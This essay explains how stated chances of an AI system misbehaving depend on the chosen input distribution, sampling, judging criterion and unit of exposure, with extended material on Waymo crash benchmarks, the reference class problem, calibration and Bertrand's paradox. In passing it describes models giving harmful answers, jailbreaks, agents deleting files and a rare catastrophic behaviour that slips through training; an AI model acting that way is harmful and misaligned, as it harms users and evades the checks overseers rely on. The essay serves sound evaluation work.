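# Which probability measure claims about an AI system's chance of misbehaving should use

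## What a stated chance of misbehaving is a chance of

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most current AI assistants are built on language models, as are agents, which also take actions on a computer. These systems sometimes misbehave. For example, an assistant might explain how to commit a crime, or an agent might delete files it should have left alone. Developers and outside evaluators often state the chance of this as a number, such as one in 100,000. Any such number depends on a probability measure, which assigns weights to the possible cases so that they sum to one. For a fair die, the obvious choice is to give each face a weight of one sixth. But an AI system's possible inputs include every text that anyone might type, so someone has to decide which of them matter and how much.

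Medicine has a smaller version of this problem. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, advises against the sentence "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it has no denominator. The guide recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which gives the group and the time span. A claim about an AI system needs both, along with an account of the model's own randomness and a test for what counts as misbehaviour.

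### The definition

Let x be an input, meaning everything the model receives before it responds: the user's message, the developer's instructions, any documents attached. D is the measure that gives each possible input its weight. M is the model and y is its output. C is the criterion, which equals 1 if y counts as misbehaviour in reply to x and 0 if it does not. The failure rate p is then

p = P[ C(x, y) = 1 ], with x ~ D and y ~ M(· | x)

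The sign ~ means "is drawn at random from", and M(· | x) is the probability distribution of the model's outputs given input x. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses nearly the same formula for a hypothetical engineering assistant and a detector that flags any suggestion that would cause large-scale harm. In that version, the output is a fixed function of the input, so only x is random.

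It helps to take the formula in two steps. Hold one input fixed and let the model answer it over and over; the share of answers that meet the criterion is that input's elicitation probability, q(x). The failure rate is the average of these, weighted by D:

p = Σ D(x) q(x)

Often D is the deployment distribution, which weights each input by how often it occurs in use. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses it to define a system's probability of failing on a randomly occurring demand. An evaluation has a test distribution, which may not resemble use. D can also describe an attacker. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team, a group that deliberately looks for failures, as a process that produces inputs, so that the team's chance of success is a failure rate. The formula works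 for all of these distributions and doesn't determine which one to use. Using the frequency in some group of similar cases raises the reference class problem, since one case belongs to many groups. Another option is to spread the weight evenly, but this leads to Bertrand's paradox, since "evenly" depends on how one describes the possibilities.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave replies of 20,000 tokens or more to randomly generated prompts (a token is a word or a piece of one). One NVIDIA model's rate was 54.5 percent under one way of generating the prompts and 0.93 percent under another. They conclude that changing the prompt distribution changes the quantity being measured, and that the model has no intrinsic failure rate that both figures approximate.

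The other source of chance is inside the model. Language models usually pick each token at random from among the likely ones, so the same question can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, first once each with the random picking switched off and then 10,000 times each with it on. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully in the first test and gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them in the second. The 74 percent includes a request whether the model answered it harmfully once in 10,000 tries or 5,000 times, so it doesn't measure how often the model answers harmfully.

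Elicitation probabilities also depend heavily on wording. When the same researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in eight million. They then had another model paraphrase the question 25 times, without trying to trick Llama, and the estimate for the worst paraphrase was 28 percent. D therefore has to weight the actual wordings, because a measure over topics is too coarse.

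A system can still have a probability of failing when its responses are not picked at random. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a trained network for aircraft that always gives the same response to the same image. The elicitation probability for each image is then 0 or 1, and the failure rate is the total weight of the images that the network gets wrong.

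The stated chance also depends on C. Angell and colleagues had a language model score each answer for harm on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or more as failures. A different cut-off would have given a different failure rate for the same answers. The judge's mistakes also matter more as misbehaviour gets rarer. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, describes a condition that affects one person in 250,000 and a test that never misses a case but wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000. Only 4.9 percent of the people who test positive have the condition. If misbehaviour were as rare as that condition, an automatic judge with the same error rates would flag about one output in 12,400, twenty times the true rate of misbehaviour.

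The last thing to specify is the unit of exposure, meaning what the rate is counted per. Pai's example is a camera system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. The system takes twelve images on the approach to a sign and confirms the sign if the network spots it in at least six. Pai allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, seven or more of them would occur together in about one taxi operation in 20,000, well within the target of one in 5,000. The same detector would therefore have a failure rate of one in ten per image and one in 20,000 per taxi operation. Pai points out that successive video frames are not independent, so the calculation serves to set the requirement, not to verify that a real system meets it. With a chatbot, by contrast, the rate is usually higher per conversation than per message, because one bad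 message is enough to spoil a conversation.

### One agent and two kinds of context

Suppose a company has an agent that looks after its files. In ordinary contexts the agent does something destructive once in a million. In a rare kind of context, say when two of its instructions contradict each other, it does so once in ten. The rare kind makes up one context in 10,000. The failure rate under the deployment distribution is

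0.9999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Now an evaluator, who quite reasonably wants a good look at both kinds, builds a test set with half of each:

0.5 × 0.000001 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05

That is 5 percent, some 4,500 times as much, for the same agent. Both figures are correct.

| Share of contexts that are of the rare kind | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
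| 1 in 10,000 (deployment) | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 (the evaluator's test set) | about 1 in 20 |

In deployment, ten out of every eleven failures come from the rare kind of context, so the failure rate is close to a tenth of that kind's share of all contexts. An evaluator who gets that share wrong by a factor of ten gets the failure rate wrong by nearly as much. The share can also change after release. If the company reorganises and contradictory instructions start appearing in one context out of 100, the agent's failure rate rises about ninetyfold, even though nobody has changed the agent.

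*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the milder example of an image classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86 percent. If the proportions matched pet ownership in Germany, roughly four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7 percent. Either tester could have reached this figure by scoring cats and dogs separately and weighting the two scores by the German proportions. The evaluator of the file agent could do the same, but would run into a difficulty with small numbers.

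### Many uses, and tests without a failure

A failure rate per use is seldom what a company or a regulator finally wants to know. They want the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure over a whole series of uses. One use passes without failure with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In deployment, the file agent's chance of misbehaving at least once is about 1 percent over 1,000 uses, 67 percent over 100,000, and nearly 100 percent over a million.

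The expected number of failures is np. The aggregate risk is close to np while np is small, but the difference grows as np approaches 1. Angell and colleagues imagine a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and put the chance of at least one at approximately 1. The exact value is 63 percent. The average is one harmful answer a day, but more than a third of days have none and some have two or three. The expected number is often more useful for comparing models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) contrasts models that are right 99.9 percent and 99.999 percent of the time, which means an expected 1,000 failures against 10 over a million queries.

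The formula also shows how a dangerous model could get through training without incident. The Alignment Research Center describes a system that behaves catastrophically with some small constant probability, even on inputs that look the same in training and in use. If that probability is one in a million, there is about a 1 percent chance that the behavior would appear in 10,000 training episodes, but it would almost certainly appear in the next ten million uses.

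This holds only if the trials are independent. Running a deterministic model a thousand times on the same input gives no more information than running it once. More generally, if each of n trials has probability p of failure and the failures come in clumps, the expected number of failures is still np, but the chance of at least one is lower than if the trials were independent.

What can an evaluator conclude from a test with no failures in it? Ask how large p could be and still leave a 5 percent chance of such a clean result. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper bound is

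p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting series of operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30. For 300,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound is one in 100,000.

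Trials bound the failure rate only for the distribution they came from. Suppose the evaluator runs the file agent through 300,000 ordinary contexts. There is a 74 percent chance that the agent never fails, in which case the evaluator correctly concludes that its failure rate in ordinary contexts is below one in 100,000. In the reorganised company, where one context in 100 is of the rare kind, the failure rate is a hundred times that bound, and testing another million ordinary contexts would not make the bound valid there.

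The rule also shows the difficulty with Wiesbrock's repair. Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 contexts of each kind and sees about 100 failures in the rare kind and none in the ordinary kind. The evaluator then knows the failure rate for the rare kind fairly well, but knows only that the rate for the ordinary kind is below 3 in 1,000. Ordinary contexts make up nearly all of deployment, so after reweighting, the upper bound on the deployment failure rate is also about 3 in 1,000, some 270 times the true rate. Reweighting corrects the mix of contexts, but the evaluator still needs enough trials of the kinds that are common in deployment.

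An upper bound on a probability should not be used as an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95 percent bound, adopted out of caution, may backfire in later calculations. Suppose a monitor has raised no false alarms on 13,000 harmless outputs, which puts the 95 percent upper bound on its false-alarm rate at about 3 in 13,000. If its operators use that bound as the rate, and real misbehaviour occurs once in 250,000 outputs, they will calculate that fewer than 2 percent of alarms are real and may stop checking them.

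### Histories, trained models and degrees of belief

In a long conversation or an agent's task, the cases to be weighted are whole histories of messages and actions. This complicates D, because the model's early outputs help to determine its later inputs, so two models with the same users will have different histories. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn conversations, defines the chance of an unsafe reply at a given turn as an average over the histories that the model actually reaches. The chance of at least one unsafe reply is then at most the sum of the chances at each turn, whether or not the turns are independent. If, at every turn reached without an unsafe reply, the model has at least a one-in-1,000 chance of giving one, then at least about 5 percent of 50-turn conversations will contain one. To estimate such a figure before release, someone has to supply the other half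 of the conversation. Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user, whose habits then become part of the measure.

A measure can also range over the models that a training process might have produced. Training involves random choices fixed by a number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models differing only in their seed are vulnerable to different jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested ways to stop models trained on the narrow task of giving risky advice from misbehaving on unrelated questions. Only one of its sets of preparatory training documents worked for every seed. Misbehaviour also began at widely different points in training for different seeds, which the averaged curves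 hide. For a company that releases a single model, it matters whether an average misbehaviour rate of 20 percent means that every model misbehaves a fifth of the time or that one model in five always does.

For that single model, "a 20 percent chance that it is one of the bad ones" is a credence, or degree of belief, rather than a frequency among its uses. One can check a frequency by counting, because it is a share of some population, but reasonable people with different starting assumptions can hold different credences. (The "95 percent" in the 3/n rule is a frequency too, since it describes how often the method gives a true bound. Turning it into a degree of belief about p takes a prior, a view of p from before the test.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* counts the question of what probabilities are among the most important in the foundations of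 the subject, and the difference between frequency and credence has practical consequences for claims about AI systems. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that an agent will wreck something on its next task at one in 1,000. The first has counted failures in a long run of similar tasks. The second is 99 percent sure that the agent is sound, and thinks that if it is not, it fails one task in ten. Over the next 10,000 independent tasks, the first engineer should expect about ten failures and be almost certain of at least one, while the second should put the chance of any failure at 1 percent.

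## Driverless cars and the choice of comparison miles

The mile is an obvious unit of exposure for driverless cars, and one company's fleet has driven enough miles to have a usable crash record. But a crash rate alone is not enough to judge whether the cars are safe. Most people want to know how it compares with the rate for human drivers, which varies a great deal with where and when they drive. The comparison therefore needs a measure over human miles, and the choice of measure can matter as much as the cars' own record.

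Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares them with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for the humans) and 82 percent fewer that injured anyone at all (0.67, compared with 3.77).

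The 95 percent reduction is based on few crashes. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 58 for the humans and three for Waymo. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 (the usual 95 percent interval for counts), but even 8.8 would be a reduction of 85 percent. The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had no serious crashes there. In Los Angeles they drove 67 million miles, so by the 3/n rule the upper bound on their rate is 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound is 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers in Atlanta would have had about a 15 percent chance of driving that far without a serious crash.

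### How Waymo builds the benchmark

Waymo starts from state crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and only the types of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for place within each county, since dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. If w(a) is the share of Waymo's miles that fall in area a, and h(a) is the human crash rate there, the benchmark is

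Σ w(a) h(a)

This is the failure rate that human drivers would have if they drove where Waymo drives. The adjustment matters because h(a) varies so much. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with human drivers in Phoenix would show a reduction of 66 percent, while comparing them with human drivers in San Francisco shows 90 percent.

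The comparison must also use the same definition of a crash for driverless cars and human drivers. Operators of driverless cars must tell the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, about any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41 percent of the collisions that Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Human crash data come mostly from police reports, which rarely cover such minor collisions, so Waymo bases its main comparisons on injuries and airbag deployments.

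NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the recorded one. Waymo raises its injury benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate may not fit these cities. It does not correct its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

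The human crash rate also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own rate includes each of its vehicles that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. An analyst who used 1.9 would make a fleet of average drivers look 1.8 times as dangerous as everyone else.

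Waymo's safety page does not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data behind it are annual averages. The company has since made this adjustment in a separate study, using hourly traffic counts. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. People drive only about 1.5 percent of their miles in those hours, while Waymo's share is about four times as large. If 6 percent of a fleet's miles fell in those hours, and humans crashed at four times their average rate during them, a benchmark that matched the fleet's hours would be about 14 percent higher than one that ignored them. On this count, the safety page therefore probably understates Waymo's advantage. Over 127 million miles, the study found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had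 at the same places and times, and 53 percent of that reduction came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

A companion study shows what would happen with a national average. Across the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States, drivers in Memphis had fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. A single national figure would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate the risk in Memphis by about as much. A driverless fleet in Boston could therefore have twice as many fatal crashes as the local drivers and still come in a third below the national average. A fleet in Memphis that halved the local rate would be 50 percent above it. (Waymo itself does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.)

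The benchmark also includes every human driver on those roads, drunk or sober, in new cars and old. Waymo defends this choice by saying that it wants to measure its cars' effect on the status quo. A comparison with sober drivers would measure something different, and nobody has good figures for how many miles people drive sober or drunk. Insurance data do allow one narrower comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the latest cars. Together, these figures imply that the latest cars had roughly a fifth fewer such claims per mile than cars in general, but Waymo's reduction is so large that this difference in the benchmark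 changes it by only two percentage points.

### What outsiders dispute

Not everyone accepts the comparison. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, treats the question as open and adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis are safer. Gizmodo's *Maybe we should pump the brakes* objects that much of the data comes from Waymo and that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research. Waymo replies that the papers were peer-reviewed and that researchers can have the raw data. For The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee looked for gaps and could name nothing obvious that the company was withholding. He agreed that it would be better if outsiders did some of the work that only Waymo has done so far, such as classifying San Francisco crashes involving human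 drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has now done its own analysis. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

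The institute had to make judgement calls to reach this figure. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects to how much cleaning the data needed and to how the researchers decided which of Waymo's crashes would have been reported to the police. For example, they assumed that a crash would not have been reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene. A different rule would give a different percentage. But Waymo's crash count would have to more than triple to reach the human rate, and it seems unlikely that the researchers wrongly excluded that many crashes.

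The result also depends on the city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's reductions as 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 in Los Angeles and 35 in San Francisco. Waymo's page shows a 90 percent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, the largest of any city. The two San Francisco figures cover different kinds of crash over different periods, so both can be right, but they give very different impressions of how the cars do there.

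Gizmodo's other complaint is about freeways. About a quarter of human driving takes place on highways and freeways, but Waymo got permission to use them around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in November 2025. Gizmodo concludes that Waymo had safer driving conditions than most humans face. This criticism doesn't seem to apply to the benchmark, which also leaves out human freeway miles. The conclusion about driving conditions is doubtful too, since Awan reports that surface streets have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile as freeways. Still, a record from city streets is poor evidence of how the cars will do at 70 miles an hour.

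Outsiders can hardly make this comparison for other companies. Operators must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Without miles, a researcher can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but the mix is easy to misread. Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48 percent fewer than the 169 predicted from the benchmark. Other types fell much further, so front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those involving human drivers. Someone who had only these shares might well conclude that the cars had a growing problem with rear-end collisions.

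### A safer system with a worse total

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that a crash rate per mile gives a valid comparison only if the benchmark matches the system's geography, road types and operating conditions. The following made-up example, with rates in crashes per million miles, shows how misleading a mismatched benchmark can be.

| | Downtown | Suburbs | Share of miles downtown | All miles |
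|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless system | 8 | 1 | 90% | 7.3 |
| Human drivers | 10 | 2 | 20% | 3.6 |

The system is safer than human drivers both downtown and in the suburbs, yet its overall rate is about twice theirs. The totals are 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 for the system and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 for the humans. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. With these rates, the system looks worse than the humans whenever it does more than about 37 percent of its driving downtown.

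Giving both sides the same mix of miles fixes the comparison, but there are two obvious mixes to choose from. If humans drove where the system drives, they would have 9.2 crashes per million miles, and the system's 7.3 would be a reduction of 21 percent. If the system drove where humans drive, it would have 2.4 crashes per million miles against their 3.6, a reduction of 33 percent. The 21 percent figure describes the service as it runs today and is the kind Waymo publishes. The 33 percent figure would interest a government considering replacing human drivers everywhere, but it depends heavily on the system's suburban record, which comes from only a tenth of its miles.

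Dividing the miles further can reverse the result again. Suppose an analyst splits the downtown miles into day and night. The system has 5 crashes per million miles by day and 17 by night, while humans have 4 and 16. Humans do half their downtown driving at night, and the system does only a quarter. The system still has the lower downtown total, 8 against 10, but only because it drives less at night. Its crash rate is higher than the human rate both by day and by night.

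Splitting the Waymo comparison by hour causes no such reversal. According to Awan, the company's cars had lower crash rates than human drivers in every time window studied. But no one can check every possible split, and some would mislead. One example is matching the cars and human drivers on whether they had just braked hard, since braking is part of how well they drive. Darkness is a reasonable factor to match on because it affects the risk and the car doesn't cause it.

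### One ride, many classes

Suppose a passenger gets into a Waymo in Atlanta at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and wonders how likely a serious crash is. The ride belongs to the class of all Waymo rides, the class of Waymo rides in Atlanta, and the class of weekend rides after midnight, and each class may have a different crash frequency. Which of these frequencies is the probability of a serious crash on this ride?

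This is the reference class problem. John Venn, the English logician, described it in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, named it. Venn imagined that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. Both statistics could be true, and a consumptive Englishman would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one he used.

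Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Waymo's benchmark more or less follows this advice. The company narrowed it from the country to the county, then to the type of road and the district. It did not at first narrow it by hour of the day, because it lacked human mileage for each hour, but did so when it got hourly traffic counts.

The advice does not help when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of Flint, a dachshund. Sixty percent of small-breed dogs live to twelve, and forty percent of boarhounds do. Dachshunds are both, and there are no figures for dachshunds. Reichenbach would have declined to give a probability that Flint lives to twelve until he had more data. Others would say the probability is between 40 and 60 percent. That seems more useful to Flint's owner, but the two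 frequencies don't guarantee that the figure for dachshunds falls in that range.

Taken literally, the advice also leads to absurd classes. The narrowest class contains only Flint, and its frequency is either 0 or 1, depending on whether he reaches twelve. One could also invent a class consisting of Flint and every dachshund that died before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but that is obviously no evidence about Flint's chances. Some theories therefore allow only classes defined by properties that support sensible generalisations. Thorn complains that these theories never explain which properties those are.

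The philosopher Henry Kyburg had a better answer for classes that are too small. He gave each class a range of plausible frequencies, and did not let a narrow class overrule a broad one if the broad class's range fits inside the narrow one's. For the passenger in Atlanta, the local record is consistent with any serious-crash rate from 0 to about 0.35 per million miles. Waymo's whole record suggests a rate of 0.002 to 0.03. The second range is inside the first, so Kyburg's rule is to use the whole record, and to ignore the lack of serious crashes in Atlanta until Waymo has driven more miles there. This seems right here, though Thorn argues that the rule sometimes keeps the broad class when it should use the narrow one.

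Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, sees no good reason to think that the frequency would converge on a true figure as the class gets narrower, and points out that it would be hard to gather evidence of this. His example is the chance that a man called Sam will die within a year. One can match Sam to other people by age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, but each added detail leaves fewer people who match, until only Sam remains.

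### Why other theories of probability do not escape

Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, *The reference class problem is your problem too*, that this problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not just frequentism, which defines a probability as a frequency in some class. The classical interpretation defines it as a share of equally possible cases, so it changes with how one lists the cases. Two tossed coins have three outcomes if one counts heads, and four if one keeps track of which coin is which. The logical interpretation defines it as the degree to which some evidence supports a claim, which depends on the evidence one includes. The propensity interpretation defines it as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and one ride is an instance of many set-ups, such as a Waymo ride, a ride at night, and a ride on a wet road.

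That leaves the subjective interpretation, on which a probability is somebody's credence. The problem disappears if credences only have to be consistent with one another, but Hájek objects that such a theory doesn't explain why anybody should be guided by probabilities. If the theory also requires credences to follow known frequencies or expert opinion, the problem returns, because the theory must then specify which frequencies or which experts.

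Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, a ride has no unconditional chance of a crash. It has one chance given that it is a Waymo ride and another given that it is a Waymo ride in Atlanta at night, and these do not contradict each other. Neither number has to be the real one, but the passenger still has to decide which to act on, and Hájek admits that his proposal does not help with that.

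### Predicting many cases at once

Insurers, hospitals and the operators of large fleets usually need many probabilities. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that this puts these organizations in a better position. Roth and Tolbert accept that data cannot settle the probability for a single individual, but they argue that two models of a whole population cannot both fit the data and still disagree widely about its members.

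The idea starts from calibration, which means that predicted probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Over a whole population this is a weak demand. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day and a forecaster who always says 50 percent. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall and quite useless, which becomes clear as soon as someone looks at the odd days alone. So Roth and Tolbert ask for calibration within groups. Let f(e) be the model's prediction for individual e, and let F(e) be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is consistent with a group S if

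E[ f(e) | e in S ] ≈ E[ F(e) | e in S ]

to within a small tolerance ε. In words, the average prediction for the group is close to the group's actual frequency. A model that is consistent with every group in some large collection at once is multicalibrated. The groups can overlap, so a model of crashes might have to be right on average about rides in Atlanta, about rides at night, and about rides in Atlanta at night.

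Computer scientists proved in 2018 that such a model always exists and can be found with a reasonable amount of data. The procedure is to find a group for which the current model's predictions are off, shift them towards the observed frequency, and repeat. Each shift lowers the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. When it does, the model is consistent with every group in the collection.

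A hospital might have two models that predict which patients will be readmitted, both consistent with the data for every group anyone has thought to check. For the same thousand patients, one model predicts an average readmission risk of 10 percent and the other 30 percent. The hospital can treat those patients as a new group and count how many are readmitted. Whatever the count, at least one model must be off by 10 percentage points or more, and the hospital can correct it in the way just described. It can repeat this until the models largely agree. In an example Roth and Tolbert work out, it takes some 800 rounds and 34,000 data points for the two models to end up within 5 percentage points of each other in 95 percent of cases, which is not much for a large hospital system.

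The result is less helpful for rare failures. A ten-mile ride has about a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious crash at Waymo's rate and about a one-in-500,000 chance at the human rate. If one model assigned every ride the first probability and another assigned every ride the second, their predictions would differ by a factor of about 20. The procedure would still count them as agreeing from the start, because the difference is far less than 5 percentage points. Telling them apart would require a tolerance tens of thousands of times as tight, and by the same formula, even one ten times as tight requires some 3,000 times as much data. For serious crashes, it is therefore still better to choose a few sensible classes and count the crashes in each.

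Hu (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. She imagines a scoring system that gives a woman called Emily a score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80 percent chance of some outcome. The system is calibrated by race and by age, so 80 percent of the white people who score 8 have the outcome, as do 80 percent of the 20-year-olds who score 8. But among people who score 8, the figure is only 67.5 percent for women and 70 percent for white 20-year-old women. Emily is in all of these groups, and calibration by race and age doesn't determine which figure is hers. Adding more groups doesn't solve the problem unless the predictions are perfect, because one can always define a group made up of the people the system gets wrong. Hu allows that multicalibration may make predictions more accurate, but denies that it establishes what an individual's score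 means.

Roth and Tolbert would not disagree about Emily, since they claim nothing about individual cases. The disagreement is more about what people want probabilities for. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that their purpose is to predict how many of a set of events will happen, not which ones. If a model's predictions are calibrated for next year's rides, their sum is the number of crashes to expect. An insurer can use that sum to set premiums, and a regulator can use it to decide whether to license the fleet. Hu is concerned with people such as defendants, whom a court has to treat as individuals, and for them a correct total is not enough.

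Dawid comes closest to giving the individual a probability. He shows that if two forecasters use the same information, and each is calibrated on every group identifiable from that information, their forecasts for individuals converge in the long run. So there is at most one right set of forecasts for a given body of information, although usually nobody can compute it. The right forecasts may change with the information. Waymo knows which streets the car will take from Atlanta's bars at two in the morning and the passenger may not, so they could put different probabilities on a crash without either being mistaken.

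## Random prompts and Bertrand's paradox

Human crash rates come from roads that people drive on. Without such a record, an instruction to pick cases at random and favour none of them can have several meanings, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889. He considered a circle and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. He asked how likely a chord, a straight line between two points of the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle if it is drawn at random.

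One way to draw the chord is to pick both ends at random on the circle. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Another way is to pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, and chords closer to the centre are longer. So the chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

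One can also pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord with that point as its midpoint. The chord is again longer than a side of the triangle if the point is less than half a radius from the centre. Those points form a disc with a quarter of the circle's area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations use the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities one has no reason to tell apart get equal probability. They differ in whether they treat equal arcs of the circle, equal lengths of a radius, or equal areas inside the circle as equally likely. One can count the faces of a die, but a circle has infinitely many chords, so "equal" requires some way to measure the size of a set of chords.

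Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, gave a simpler version. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But the same cubes have faces with areas of up to 4 square centimetres, and if all areas are equally likely, the probability of a face of 1 square centimetre or less is 1/4. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, the probability of a volume of 1 cubic centimetre or less is 1/8. Spreading the probability evenly over edge lengths puts half of it into the smallest eighth of the volumes, so a person who is indifferent about edges can't also be indifferent about volumes.

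### Moving the circle

The principle has still had successes. Van Fraassen describes one from the eighteenth century, Buffon's needle. Someone drops a needle on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. If all distances from the nearest line and all angles are equally likely, the needle crosses a line with probability 1/π, or about 32 percent. People have tried this many times and got results very close to that figure.

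Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, pointed out that James Clerk Maxwell had correctly predicted the viscosity of gases from little more than a judgement about which cases were equally possible. Jaynes wanted an account of indifference that would keep such successes, and he argued that Bertrand's problem has a definite answer too. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, or which way the observer is facing, so if it has a single right answer, that answer can't depend on any of these.

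Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Let R be the circle's radius and r the distance from its centre to the midpoint of the chord that a straw makes. Turning the circle must make no difference, so only r matters, and not the direction. Changing the size must make no difference either. Draw a smaller circle around the same centre. Some of the straws cross it as well, and a person who can see only the smaller circle faces exactly the same problem, so the answer there has to be the same. Jaynes showed that this leaves only distributions of the form

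P(r ≤ t) = (t/R)^q

for some positive number q. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when r is less than R/2, so the answer must be (1/2)^q.

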